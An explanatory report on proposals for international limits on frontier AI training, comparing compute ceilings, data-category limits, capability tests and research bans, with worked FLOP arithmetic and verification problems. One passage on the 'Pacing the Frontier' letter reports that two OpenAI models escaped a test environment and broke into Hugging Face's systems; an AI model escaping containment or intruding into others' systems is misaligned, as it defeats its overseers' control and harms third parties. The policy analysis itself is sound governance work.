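# International limits on frontier AI training by data category and tested capability

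## How frontier models are trained, and what an agreement could limit

International limits on frontier AI training are rules agreed between states on how anyone may build frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at least as capable as today's most advanced systems. States already control several dangerous technologies by treaty, and researchers, company heads and campaigners have proposed doing the same for AI. Different proposals would restrict the computing power used to build a model, the data it learns from, the abilities it shows in tests, or the research that leads to it. The effect of each restriction would depend on how developers make a model.

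### The stages of training

A large language model, the type behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with billions of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. In the first stage, pre-training, developers gather an enormous body of text (web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code) and split it into tokens, pieces that average a little less than a word. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would have made the actual next token more probable, and makes those changes. This process repeats over trillions of tokens.

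Developers do not choose a model's abilities one by one during pre-training. Predicting the next line of a chemistry paper takes some knowledge of chemistry, and predicting the next line of a program takes some knowledge of programming, so the model learns a good deal of both. Pre-training is the slowest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), and a company can postpone the whole stage. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced on 30 November 2026 that it would delay the pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks while smaller-scale research continued.

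A model that has only been pre-trained continues text and does little else. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. In post-training, developers prepare the model for use by training it further on sample conversations that show the behavior they want. They then usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a task and a scoring rule grades them. The algorithm raises the probability of the token sequences that scored well and lowers that of the rest.

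A training environment consists of a task and a rule for scoring attempts at it. One environment might contain a program with a bug and a set of automatic checks, with an attempt earning a point if it passes every check. By practicing on many thousands of such tasks, a model can acquire skills that no document in its pre-training data spelled out. This complicates any rule about data, because a model can learn a restricted skill from practice as well as from documents.

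Two other sources of training material further complicate limits on data categories. Synthetic data is model-written text used for training, such as solutions to mathematics problems that a program has checked. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. A dataset with no virology papers can still contain virology knowledge if the teacher learned from such papers. The student also needs much less computing power than the teacher did to reach a given level of skill. Distillation does not require the cooperation of the teacher's owner, since anyone who can put questions to a model can collect its answers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants US agencies to help companies counter what it calls adversarial distillation of American models.

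### Measuring a training run

The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. One such operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. For pre-training, a standard estimate is:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, or four more per parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for those models the formula counts only the active ones.

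This section uses a hypothetical training run with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens as its example throughout. Pre-training would take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would finish in about 70 days. A model with half the active parameters and twice the text would need the same amount of compute, whether the text was poetry or pathogen research.

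Post-training adds more compute. Suppose that during reinforcement learning the model writes a trillion tokens of attempts and then learns from all of them. Writing takes two operations per parameter per token and learning takes six, so this stage adds about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 7 per cent of the pre-training compute. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, their review of treaty proposals, that people disagree about whether a legal limit should count post-training. One draft they review, by Tolga Bilge, sets an absolute ceiling of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which the example run exceeds only if post-training is counted.

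### Four things an agreement could limit

The table applies one possible rule of each kind to the example run and gives what an inspector could look at, and when.

| Limit on | Possible rule | Before training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | No run above 10^25 FLOP | Notice of the planned size; access to chips | Chip use and electricity | The total, from records |
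| Data | No virology papers among the 20 trillion tokens | Contents of the dataset | Whether the run uses that dataset | Little, unless the developer kept records |
| Tested capability | Stop when tests show expert skill at breaking into computer networks | Forecasts only | Tests on saved copies of the model | Tests on the finished model |
| Research activity | The finished model may not help to design its successor for 60 days | Research plans | Records of what staff and models work on | The same records, for as long as the ban lasts |

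Computing power is the easiest of these to settle in advance. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the Secretary-General's panel of independent scientists, describes one procedure in which developers notify their government or an international body before they train a highly capable model, and the firms that supply large-scale computing power confirm the notice before they grant access. Most treaty proposals start from a computing-power threshold, including the draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, but developers may still train them.

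Timing matters more with data, because inspectors can read a dataset while it exists as text, but after training its influence survives only as small adjustments spread over billions of parameters. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that current methods of examining a model's inner workings cannot reliably prove anything to another party. Some inspection of data already happens domestically. Chinese regulators may examine the training data and algorithms behind any generative AI service offered to the public in mainland China, according to Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed for The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. A numerical cap on data would also need a unit. Tokens are easy to count, but Scholefield and colleagues cite earlier work that found no objective or standardised way to measure the amount and quality of training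 data together.

A capability limit can take effect only once training is under way, because a model must exist before anyone can test it. Scholefield and colleagues report that PauseAI, a campaign group, included expected capabilities in its proposed threshold but conceded that they are hard to predict. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, and testers can examine each one, but a low score halfway through is weak evidence about the finished model because later stages may add the skill being tested. Companies have already adopted capability thresholds for themselves. Twelve had published frontier safety policies by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found capability thresholds in every policy it studied for the first edition. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,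 wants something similar in American law. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese-language account of his November essay, describes one option to restrict the computing power that companies use to raise capability and another to forbid them to train and deploy models past a given level of capability without matching safeguards. He prefers the second and would leave the exact thresholds to regulators.

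The fourth kind of limit covers what people and machines do between training runs, mainly automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. IFP proposes that the government specify which of these activities are likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds for them, and encourage companies that cross a threshold to move staff and computing power to safety work or to applications of existing models. Amodei's essay contains a blunter version, a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days in which a company could not use a markedly stronger new model to improve the next one. Because research is continuous, inspectors visiting on a fixed date would see very little of it. A research limit would probably need something like the independent evaluators Amodei wants inside each laboratory, with the same access as employees.

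An agreement could combine the four. Scholefield and colleagues would first screen training runs by computing power. Runs above a threshold would have to undergo audits of the model and of the developer's security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable.

### What verification means

In an agreement between rivals, verification means that one party shows its compliance to another that does not trust it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says verification helps detect violations, deters them, and lets compliant parties show that they comply. The Board adds that checks should not compromise the model's security or reveal the developer's proprietary information, a condition that makes verification harder for AI.

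Suppose the example run took place in the United States, under a rule against training on virology papers. To satisfy China, the American side would have to show that the dataset contains no such papers, that the finished model came from that dataset, and that nobody was training a second model on virology elsewhere. Chinese inspectors could check the dataset by reading all 20 trillion tokens, but that would give them one of the developer's most valuable assets. Even full access to the declared run would not rule out a second run elsewhere.

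Domestic oversight gives the other country little assurance. Washington has no particular reason to believe what a Chinese regulator reports to Beijing about a Chinese company, and the same is true for Beijing when an evaluator works inside an American laboratory. A promise without any inspection offers even less assurance. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how it would work.

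### Why the question is live

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control, and that society may need the option to gain time. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) stressed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

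The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a count in which the signers made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's, based on staff totals from LinkedIn. The timing probably helped, as OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

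The agreement of so many insiders at rival companies is good evidence of what they fear, but weaker evidence that they are right. IFP, which put the number of signers at over 1,300, pointed out that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims and that "pacing" could cover many policies. It found empirical support for rapid progress towards automated research, but mixed evidence on whether this has sped up AI as a whole. Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested a faster trend with its recent Mythos models, while independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected instead, in comments that thezvi reproduces, that the letter's wording played down the danger. The signers also did not say which of the four limits their tools should serve.

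News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no international agreement in force that limits how anyone trains a model. China and the United States have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but no details of their content or timing followed, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Within the United States, six technology companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House, but its reported milestones don't restrict training runs. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists an external auditor for model safety by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls and a first compliance review by a board committee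 by 31 January 2027.

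## The case for limiting computing power first

Developers can calculate a training run's total FLOP in advance, but not what the finished model will be able to do. Some researchers would therefore base an agreement on limits to computing power, with supporting rules for data and capability. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) presents a draft treaty whose main provision is a worldwide ban on development above an agreed amount of computing power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked the idea out in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their fifteen draft articles are meant to prevent the creation of AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, which they think could cause human extinction.

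### Why count operations

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability itself, but by the time tests show that a model could cause a catastrophe, it already exists as a file that someone could copy or steal. An agreement would then have to control how people use that model as well as how they train new ones, and supervising use takes more invasive measures. A ceiling on total FLOP applies before the model is trained.

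MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives further reasons, adapted from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, and they cost more to train. A developer who has estimated the total computing power in advance is unlikely to exceed the limit by accident, but could easily exceed a capability threshold that way. Outsiders can also check this total, because every operation has to run on a chip.

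Advanced chips are unusually easy to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that few firms can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to the building that houses it. Training data is harder to track because a collection of virology papers, for example, fits on a portable drive.

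None of this settles where negotiators should set the limit. Developers can use formulas called scaling laws to predict how a model's error in guessing the next token falls as pre-training grows. But the error means little by itself, as MIRI points out, and nobody can reliably use it to predict whether a model could, say, do AI research unaided. The formulas also hold only while algorithms and data quality stay fixed. Because of this uncertainty, MIRI's researchers propose a limit well below the computing power used to train the largest existing models. They compare the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance.

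### What the draft would ban and inspect

The training article sorts runs by size. Anyone may train below 10^22 FLOP without approval. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and the parties would ban runs above 10^24. A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on post-training is meant to stop people from greatly improving models that existed when the agreement took effect. As of mid-2025, there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall those models, so using them would stay legal.

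The wording fits this purpose only loosely. It defines post-training as any run after a model's pre-training, so it would cover new models too. It also sets the ceiling for each run separately, with no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model.

The draft measures hardware against the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, or 10^24 in two years, if they always ran at their full rated speed. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, the speed in the previous section's example run, reaching 10^24 would take almost five years. Any cluster larger than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility.

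Suppose a company wants to train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Its government reports the run to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspecting body, and discloses the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The body's staff get supervised access to the data, on site or through an approved secure system. The files they open are logged, and the data is protected against copying. If the company withholds data, the body may refuse the run. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility then check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both must consent in writing before training starts, so an inspector from either country could block a run by a company from the other.

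During the run, the Technical Body can ask for saved copies of the model. If it finds worrying capabilities or behavior, it can order a pause of that run, or of a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. It may also test finished models to learn whether the FLOP thresholds need to change. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues add that reviewers could search the data for signs that a developer is preparing a model for a specific dangerous task, such as automating AI research.

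Limits on data and capabilities therefore remain as loose secondary rules. The training article lists no forbidden categories of data and sets no score at which a capability becomes worrying, so officials would decide case by case. Their judgment matters most when a model of permitted size learns one dangerous skill very well, because the FLOP count does not depend on what the model is trained on.

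The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a variant, *Article IV*, that is less demanding for developers. Approval is automatic if the inspecting body does not respond within 30 days, although it can extend the deadline, and the variant has no list of permitted methods. Both versions allow exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

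### Where eight proposals draw the line

Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate the thresholds in eight proposals. Four give numbers: the MIRI draft, a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues. The other four, by Wasil and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, focus on verification and do not specify a number.

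With reinforcement learning included, the example run takes about 2.56 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | The example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 (post-training 10^23) | 10^22 | Banned; about 26 times the ceiling |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | No number | Banned; about 2.6 times the ceiling |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | Allowed with a licence |
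| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | Allowed with a licence |
| The four on verification | No number | No number | Undetermined |

The highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest. MIRI estimates that a training run of 10^24 operations costs around a million dollars, so a run of 10^27 would cost about a billion at the same price per operation. Under the MIRI ceiling, a developer who kept the example's ratio of 100 tokens per parameter could train a model of about 41 billion parameters on 4.1 trillion tokens.

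If the company had finished pre-training the example model before the MIRI agreement took effect, it could keep the model, but the planned reinforcement learning would use 16 times the computing power allowed for post-training. The model could learn from only about 62 billion tokens of its own attempts instead of the planned trillion.

Two of the plans also cap the speed of computing. Miotti and colleagues set the cap at 10^19 operations a second and require a licence from 10^17, while Aguirre sets the cap at 10^20 and requires a licence from 10^18. The example's ten thousand chips sustain 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so they would need a licence under both plans. Miotti and colleagues set no FLOP figure for post-training. They instead require a licence for changes that increase a model's capability, so someone would still have to judge capability.

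A ceiling below current practice has precedents in arms control. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships. They add that precedent shows states can adopt such a rule, not that it would work for AI.

Low ceilings are also harder to enforce. At the example's speed, a thousand chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month, and a site of that size is much easier to hide than one with 100,000 chips. MIRI acknowledges that higher thresholds are easier to monitor, but gives the point little weight.

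### Whether FLOP still tracks capability

All these numbers are based on the assumption that the size of a training run is a fair guide to what the model can do. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this assumption is weakening. Lawmakers adopted it while developers were getting most of their gains from larger pre-training runs. The European Union's 10^25 threshold depends on it, though regulators can also designate a model on other grounds. President Biden's executive order on AI used 10^26 as a threshold for coverage until President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

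By early 2025, leading companies had reportedly found their latest big pre-training runs disappointing, and companies were finding gains elsewhere. Reasoning models use extra computing power to work through problems users give them, and their developers appear to train them partly on synthetic data. Caputo cites an estimate that the world holds about 300 trillion tokens of text, when leading models were using around 15 trillion. If pre-training stalls, he expects rivals to catch up and chips to become less scarce. Regulators would then lose the short list of large companies that makes a compute threshold easy to apply.

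His forecast was conditional, and he allowed that technical breakthroughs could restore the old pattern. But the objection holds even without a stall, because it only requires that capability grow faster than the FLOP count indicates, which both sides accept. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a critique from the AI developer Cohere, distinguishes computing power from both capability and risk. MIRI concedes that better data and algorithms often produce a more capable model with less computing power, and that the effects of post-training and of computing power spent when the model is used are uncertain. In the example run, reinforcement learning adds only 7 per cent to the pre-training total, but it could account for a much larger share of the model's skill at a task such as breaking into computer networks.

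Distillation opens another gap because the MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters. On a plain reading, the operations a teacher model uses to write synthetic data do not count towards the student's total. Since models from before the agreement would remain in use, a student trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP could learn from a teacher trained with fifty times as much. The FLOP count would not reveal this, though inspectors might notice it when they examined the data.

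Algorithms also improve steadily. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a developer could match the example run with about 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the ceiling that bans it today. The draft is a year old, so by the same estimate its ceiling now permits capabilities that would have taken about three times as many operations when the draft was written. MIRI says more recent data suggest a faster trend. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress.

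A fixed ceiling on total FLOP would therefore become less effective within a few years unless something also stopped algorithms and data from improving. Controls on chips would probably remain effective for longer. Caputo himself observes that companies with large data centers can use their computing power to generate synthetic data and run longer reasoning, so hardware may remain a bottleneck even after the size of a single training run is no longer a good measure of capability.

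### Lowering the line and restricting research

The MIRI draft lets the head of the Technical Body change a threshold immediately if delay would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto, so either country could stop the thresholds from falling as algorithms improve.

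Even if both countries were willing, repeated cuts would reach a practical limit. To keep pace with a threefold annual gain, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden facilities is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the threshold drops. Scher and colleagues foresee ordinary consumer computers eventually becoming powerful enough to be dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those machines and consider it morally undesirable to try.

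The draft would therefore slow progress in algorithms as well. It would restrict research that significantly raises the capability of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence or dramatically cuts the computing power needed to get there. It would also cover methods for training outside monitored facilities, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A division of the Technical Body would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning researchers could continue under monitoring. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities. The list of permitted training methods would help enforce the ban, because an unfamiliar algorithm in a declared run would be evidence of illegal research.

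Enforcement would require monitoring researchers. Inspectors could interview them and track their employment, and the United States and China could place auditors in selected organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff in total, few enough to make the task imaginable. They admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed. They cite American law on nuclear secrets as a precedent, although the courts have never settled whether its restrictions on privately created information are constitutional.

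A halt would have considerable drawbacks, and the draft lists many of them: lost benefits from better AI, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, losses for industry and financial markets, and powers that a government could abuse. It calls restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but argues that an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of both extinction and tyranny, so the halt should last until the dangers are under control, possibly for decades. A reader who thinks superintelligence is distant, or easier to make safe, has much less reason to accept these drawbacks.

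The research ban also weakens the claim that limiting computing power lets negotiators avoid the hard definitions. MIRI expects FLOP to track capability best while restrictions hold back algorithmic progress. To apply those restrictions, officials must decide whether a new method raises capability "significantly" or cuts computing needs "dramatically". These are again judgments about capability, and officials must make them before anyone has trained a large model with the method. The book website's *Article VIII* leaves less to judgment. It covers any improvement in frontier methods that raises capability or efficiency, and all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning. That rule would be easier to apply, but it would bring a great deal of ordinary computer science under international control.

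## The case for limiting what models are trained on

A ceiling on total FLOP holds back a model for cancer screening as much as one for designing pathogens. Supporters of data limits instead want states to restrict training data on subjects that could teach a model a few dangerous skills, and to leave developers free to improve everything else.

Most uses of AI are harmless, and the list of abilities that could plausibly cause a catastrophe is short: helping to build biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer networks, and automating AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, concludes that certain types of data are disproportionately responsible for dangerous capabilities, and that filtering works against some of them. Developers can filter data before the model exists, so a limit on data can take effect as early as a limit on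 the number of training operations, which is the main attraction of counting operations. If a model never learned to culture a dangerous virus, a thief can't steal that knowledge and a clever user can't extract it, whereas a model that only refuses to answer still has it. Several developers have publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from their pre-training data, according to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of the technique, so an agreement would extend a practice that companies have already begun.

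People who prefer a ceiling on computing power also have reason to want data limits, since a ceiling alone would not stop progress, as Finke notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher wants a lasting halt to cover computing power, data and algorithms together. Scher also cites a finding that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Nobody could reliably find every cluster of that size, and AI systems doing the research would be harder to find than human researchers. A large training run is much easier to detect, so governments may do better to stop a model from learning to do AI research than to police what its copies do later.

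### A monopoly on dangerous training runs

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, proposes a limit of this kind in *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. Differential development means influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that helpful ones come before dangerous ones. Most plans for an international AI project would put all frontier training inside the project, which would also stop companies from developing the most helpful capabilities. MacAskill would give the project a monopoly only on training runs that exceed a FLOP threshold and are intended to give a model a catastrophic ability. By that he means the ability to meaningfully automate machine-learning research, machine-learning engineering or chip design, or to produce technologies such as engineered pathogens.

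He ranks automated AI research as the most worrying ability because he thinks the other dangers follow from it. Once AI systems can do all the research, he expects progress to accelerate so sharply that systems people can easily control are soon replaced by ones they may not control at all. Governments would have little time to respond to new technologies, and a small lead could become a decisive advantage over rivals. If he is right, a rule against this ability would also delay many of the others. The rule would achieve less if a shortage of chips already slows research, and Scher notes that there is no public answer to how much the shortage does so.

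MacAskill offers two versions. Under one, companies need permission for any training run above the threshold. They get it if the project trusts them, they accept oversight, and they agree not to try to meaningfully improve the automation of AI research. Under the other, companies don't need permission, but it is illegal to make a model above the threshold that meaningfully improves automated AI research. He calls the permission version more restrictive and the ban riskier. A permission system lets officials question a company about its plans and data before training starts. Under a ban, a company that misjudges its run may find out only after it has built the forbidden model.

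Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty that uses the permission version. Members would need approval to train above 10^27 FLOP, and oversight would verify that they were not giving the model the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. The example run uses about 2.56 × 10^25 FLOP, one thirty-ninth of the threshold, so it would not need approval even if the company trained the model only on AI research. If efficiency triples every year, as the MIRI draft assumes, a run of that size could match what 10^27 FLOP achieves today in a little over three years. The international project could lower the threshold to account for this. But most of its decisions need only a simple majority, and the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, so it could probably set the threshold alone. China could join but would not be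 a founding member, so the treaty is closer to a rule for an American-led coalition than an agreement between rivals.

MacAskill accepts that nobody may be able to specify exactly which capabilities are forbidden. He compares the offense to financial fraud, which is illegal although no law lists every way to commit it. Only a handful of companies could afford runs above the threshold, so the project could audit each model's capabilities at intervals during training or place supervisors on the companies' staff. Violators would risk prison or a ban on further training, while companies that complied could still make large profits. The comparison works well within one country, where courts settle what counts as fraud. But the United States and China have no court whose rulings on AI both would accept, and a vague offense would make it easy for each to accuse the other.

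The proposal limits what a training run may aim at but does not restrict its data. Inspectors cannot observe an aim directly, however, and the best evidence of it is usually the text and training environments that a company has collected or paid for, so they would still have to examine the data.

The other half of the proposal is to encourage helpful capabilities, such as forecasting, policy analysis, ethical reasoning and finding agreements that benefit both sides. Governments could pay for these through grants, prizes or advance purchase commitments. Countries outside the project would share many of the benefits and have less reason to race. MacAskill suggests that the United States would gain even if a rival had AI that was good at finding mutually beneficial treaties. He also warns that the rules might miss a dangerous capability, and that third parties might add a forbidden one to a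 permitted model by fine-tuning it (a short period of further training). Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the work as unfinished and notes that he is unsure whether the approach is technically feasible.

### A list of permitted subjects

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, would apply a similar selection to post-training. Under its proposal for whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and read their internal records. They could see which broad capabilities a post-training dataset targets, such as coding, computer use or medical diagnosis, and governments could choose which of these may advance. The commentary suggests permitting safety training, which makes a model harder to trick or less likely to misbehave, and narrow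 scientific work in fields such as medicine. It would also permit formally verified code, which comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification.

Inspectors would also measure how much more capable and efficient the model became during post-training. If the gain was too large, they could forbid the company from deploying the model or using the kinds of environments that produced the gain. Even safety training would have to pass this test. The test is necessary because companies could interpret the permitted subjects very broadly. A model that practices writing verified code also gets practice in mathematics and programming, and a company could describe a good deal of general reasoning as medical. The test needs a threshold for how large a gain is too large, and the commentary doesn't give one.

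A list of permitted subjects has one clear advantage over a list of forbidden ones. If the two governments cannot agree about a new kind of environment, training on it stays illegal, whereas a list of forbidden subjects would leave it legal. The drawback is that useful fields nobody thought to include also have to wait for approval.

Inspectors could probably apply such a list to post-training more easily than to web text, because companies buy much of their post-training material from specialist suppliers. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher 2026) describes firms that build training environments to order. A realistic copy of a workplace chat system costs around $300,000. By one industry count, four American firms hold more than 75 per cent of the market. Inspectors would therefore learn a lot from contracts and invoices about what a company was trying to teach its model.

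Dagher himself wants to protect the American lead. The six largest Chinese developers reportedly spend over $500 million a year with American data companies, and he wants the US government to stop those sales. His proposed rule covers several categories of data, including expert-written examples of reasoning and reinforcement-learning environments, but exempts open-source environments and public datasets. A limit on training could not include that exemption, because a model learns as much from a free environment as from an identical one the developer bought.

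### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes a simpler option called "train without dangerous information". Countries would agree on knowledge that models should not have, and developers would filter it out of the training data. Scher and Thiergart think this would be moderately easy to do but harder to verify. Inspectors might have to repeat parts of a training run to check that the developer used the filtered data.

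They mention two further problems. Advanced models may acquire dangerous knowledge without being explicitly trained on it. The parties also have to define that knowledge beforehand, and the definition could help spread it. For example, a precise description of the steps that make a virus more transmissible would help anyone who wanted to carry them out.

Broader categories would reveal less about which information is dangerous, because a terrorist would learn nothing from a treaty that restricts "virology methods". Filtering also seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But a broad category would remove vaccine research along with weapons research. Anthropic has tested a possible solution on models of up to 5 billion parameters. Its method stores the knowledge from each sensitive domain in a separate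 module, and deleting the module removed the ability about as well as never training on the data. If an agreement relied on this method, inspectors would have to check which copies of a model still had the module.

### Drafting the rule

None of these proposals includes a full set of data categories. The table shows what such a set might look like for the example run, with subjects chosen only for illustration.

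| Category | Text | Training environments | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | Methods for making pathogens more dangerous | Breaking into computer networks; improving AI training methods | The run contains none |
| Capped | Machine-learning papers | Machine-learning engineering | The amount is below the cap |
| Free | Everything else | Medicine, safety training, ordinary software | Nothing restricted carries this label |

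Sorting real documents into such categories is a separate task, and biologists have proposed schemes for their field. But even with perfect sorting, bans would be harder to verify than caps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) surveys ways to check rules on large-scale AI, and it covers a rule on 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data. Baker and colleagues do not claim that the same methods would work for 100 per cent, because a developer could break that rule with very little computing power.

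Training the example model on 100 million tokens of banned text takes only 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^8, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. A thousand chips at the speed assumed earlier would finish in five minutes. An agreement would naturally ban the most dangerous material outright, but inspectors would find compliance with that rule the hardest to confirm.

China's Commerce Ministry has drafted a rule that combines a data category with a size threshold, though it would restrict exports, not training. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, it would cover core technology for models trained on "important data" that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on certain measures. China's cyberspace regulator defines important data as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.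 A definition this broad can work in one country because the regulator decides what it means. In a treaty, two regulators would have to interpret it the same way, and someone would also have to keep the list of restricted data categories up to date.

China revises its export catalogue regularly, and Dagher would let a government agency update his categories. An international list would need the same flexibility, but each country would want a say in changes that affect its companies. Negotiators could borrow the MIRI draft's emergency procedure for changing FLOP thresholds.

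The agreement would also need a rule for training already under way. Pre-training the example model takes about 70 days, so a new ban could take effect after the model had already learned the material. Starting again would waste weeks of computing. Applying the list as it stood on the day the developer registered the dataset would avoid this, but it would also allow training on some newly restricted material.

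### What to count

Tokens are the obvious unit for a cap on text. If a restricted category may make up at most 0.5 per cent of pre-training tokens, the example run of 20 trillion tokens may include 100 billion from that category. If the company doubles the run to 40 trillion tokens, the allowance also doubles, although the subject is no less dangerous. An absolute cap of 100 billion tokens would not change with the size of the run.

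| Pre-training tokens | Allowed by a 0.5% share cap | Allowed by a 100-billion-token cap | Allowed if both apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 5 billion | 100 billion (10% of the run) | 5 billion |
| 20 trillion | 100 billion | 100 billion (0.5%) | 100 billion |
| 40 trillion | 200 billion | 100 billion (0.25%) | 100 billion |

A share cap gives the largest developers the largest allowance, while an absolute cap lets a developer put its whole allowance into a small, specialized model. Applying both caps prevents both problems. The caps would also have to cover a model's whole training history, or a developer could split its training into several runs and claim a new allowance for each.

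A cap of 100 billion tokens may not limit virology at all. If a scientific paper averages 10,000 tokens, the cap would allow ten million papers, probably far more than virologists have ever published. Percentage caps make sense only for subjects that make up a large part of the data, and a rare subject such as virology needs a much lower absolute cap or a ban.

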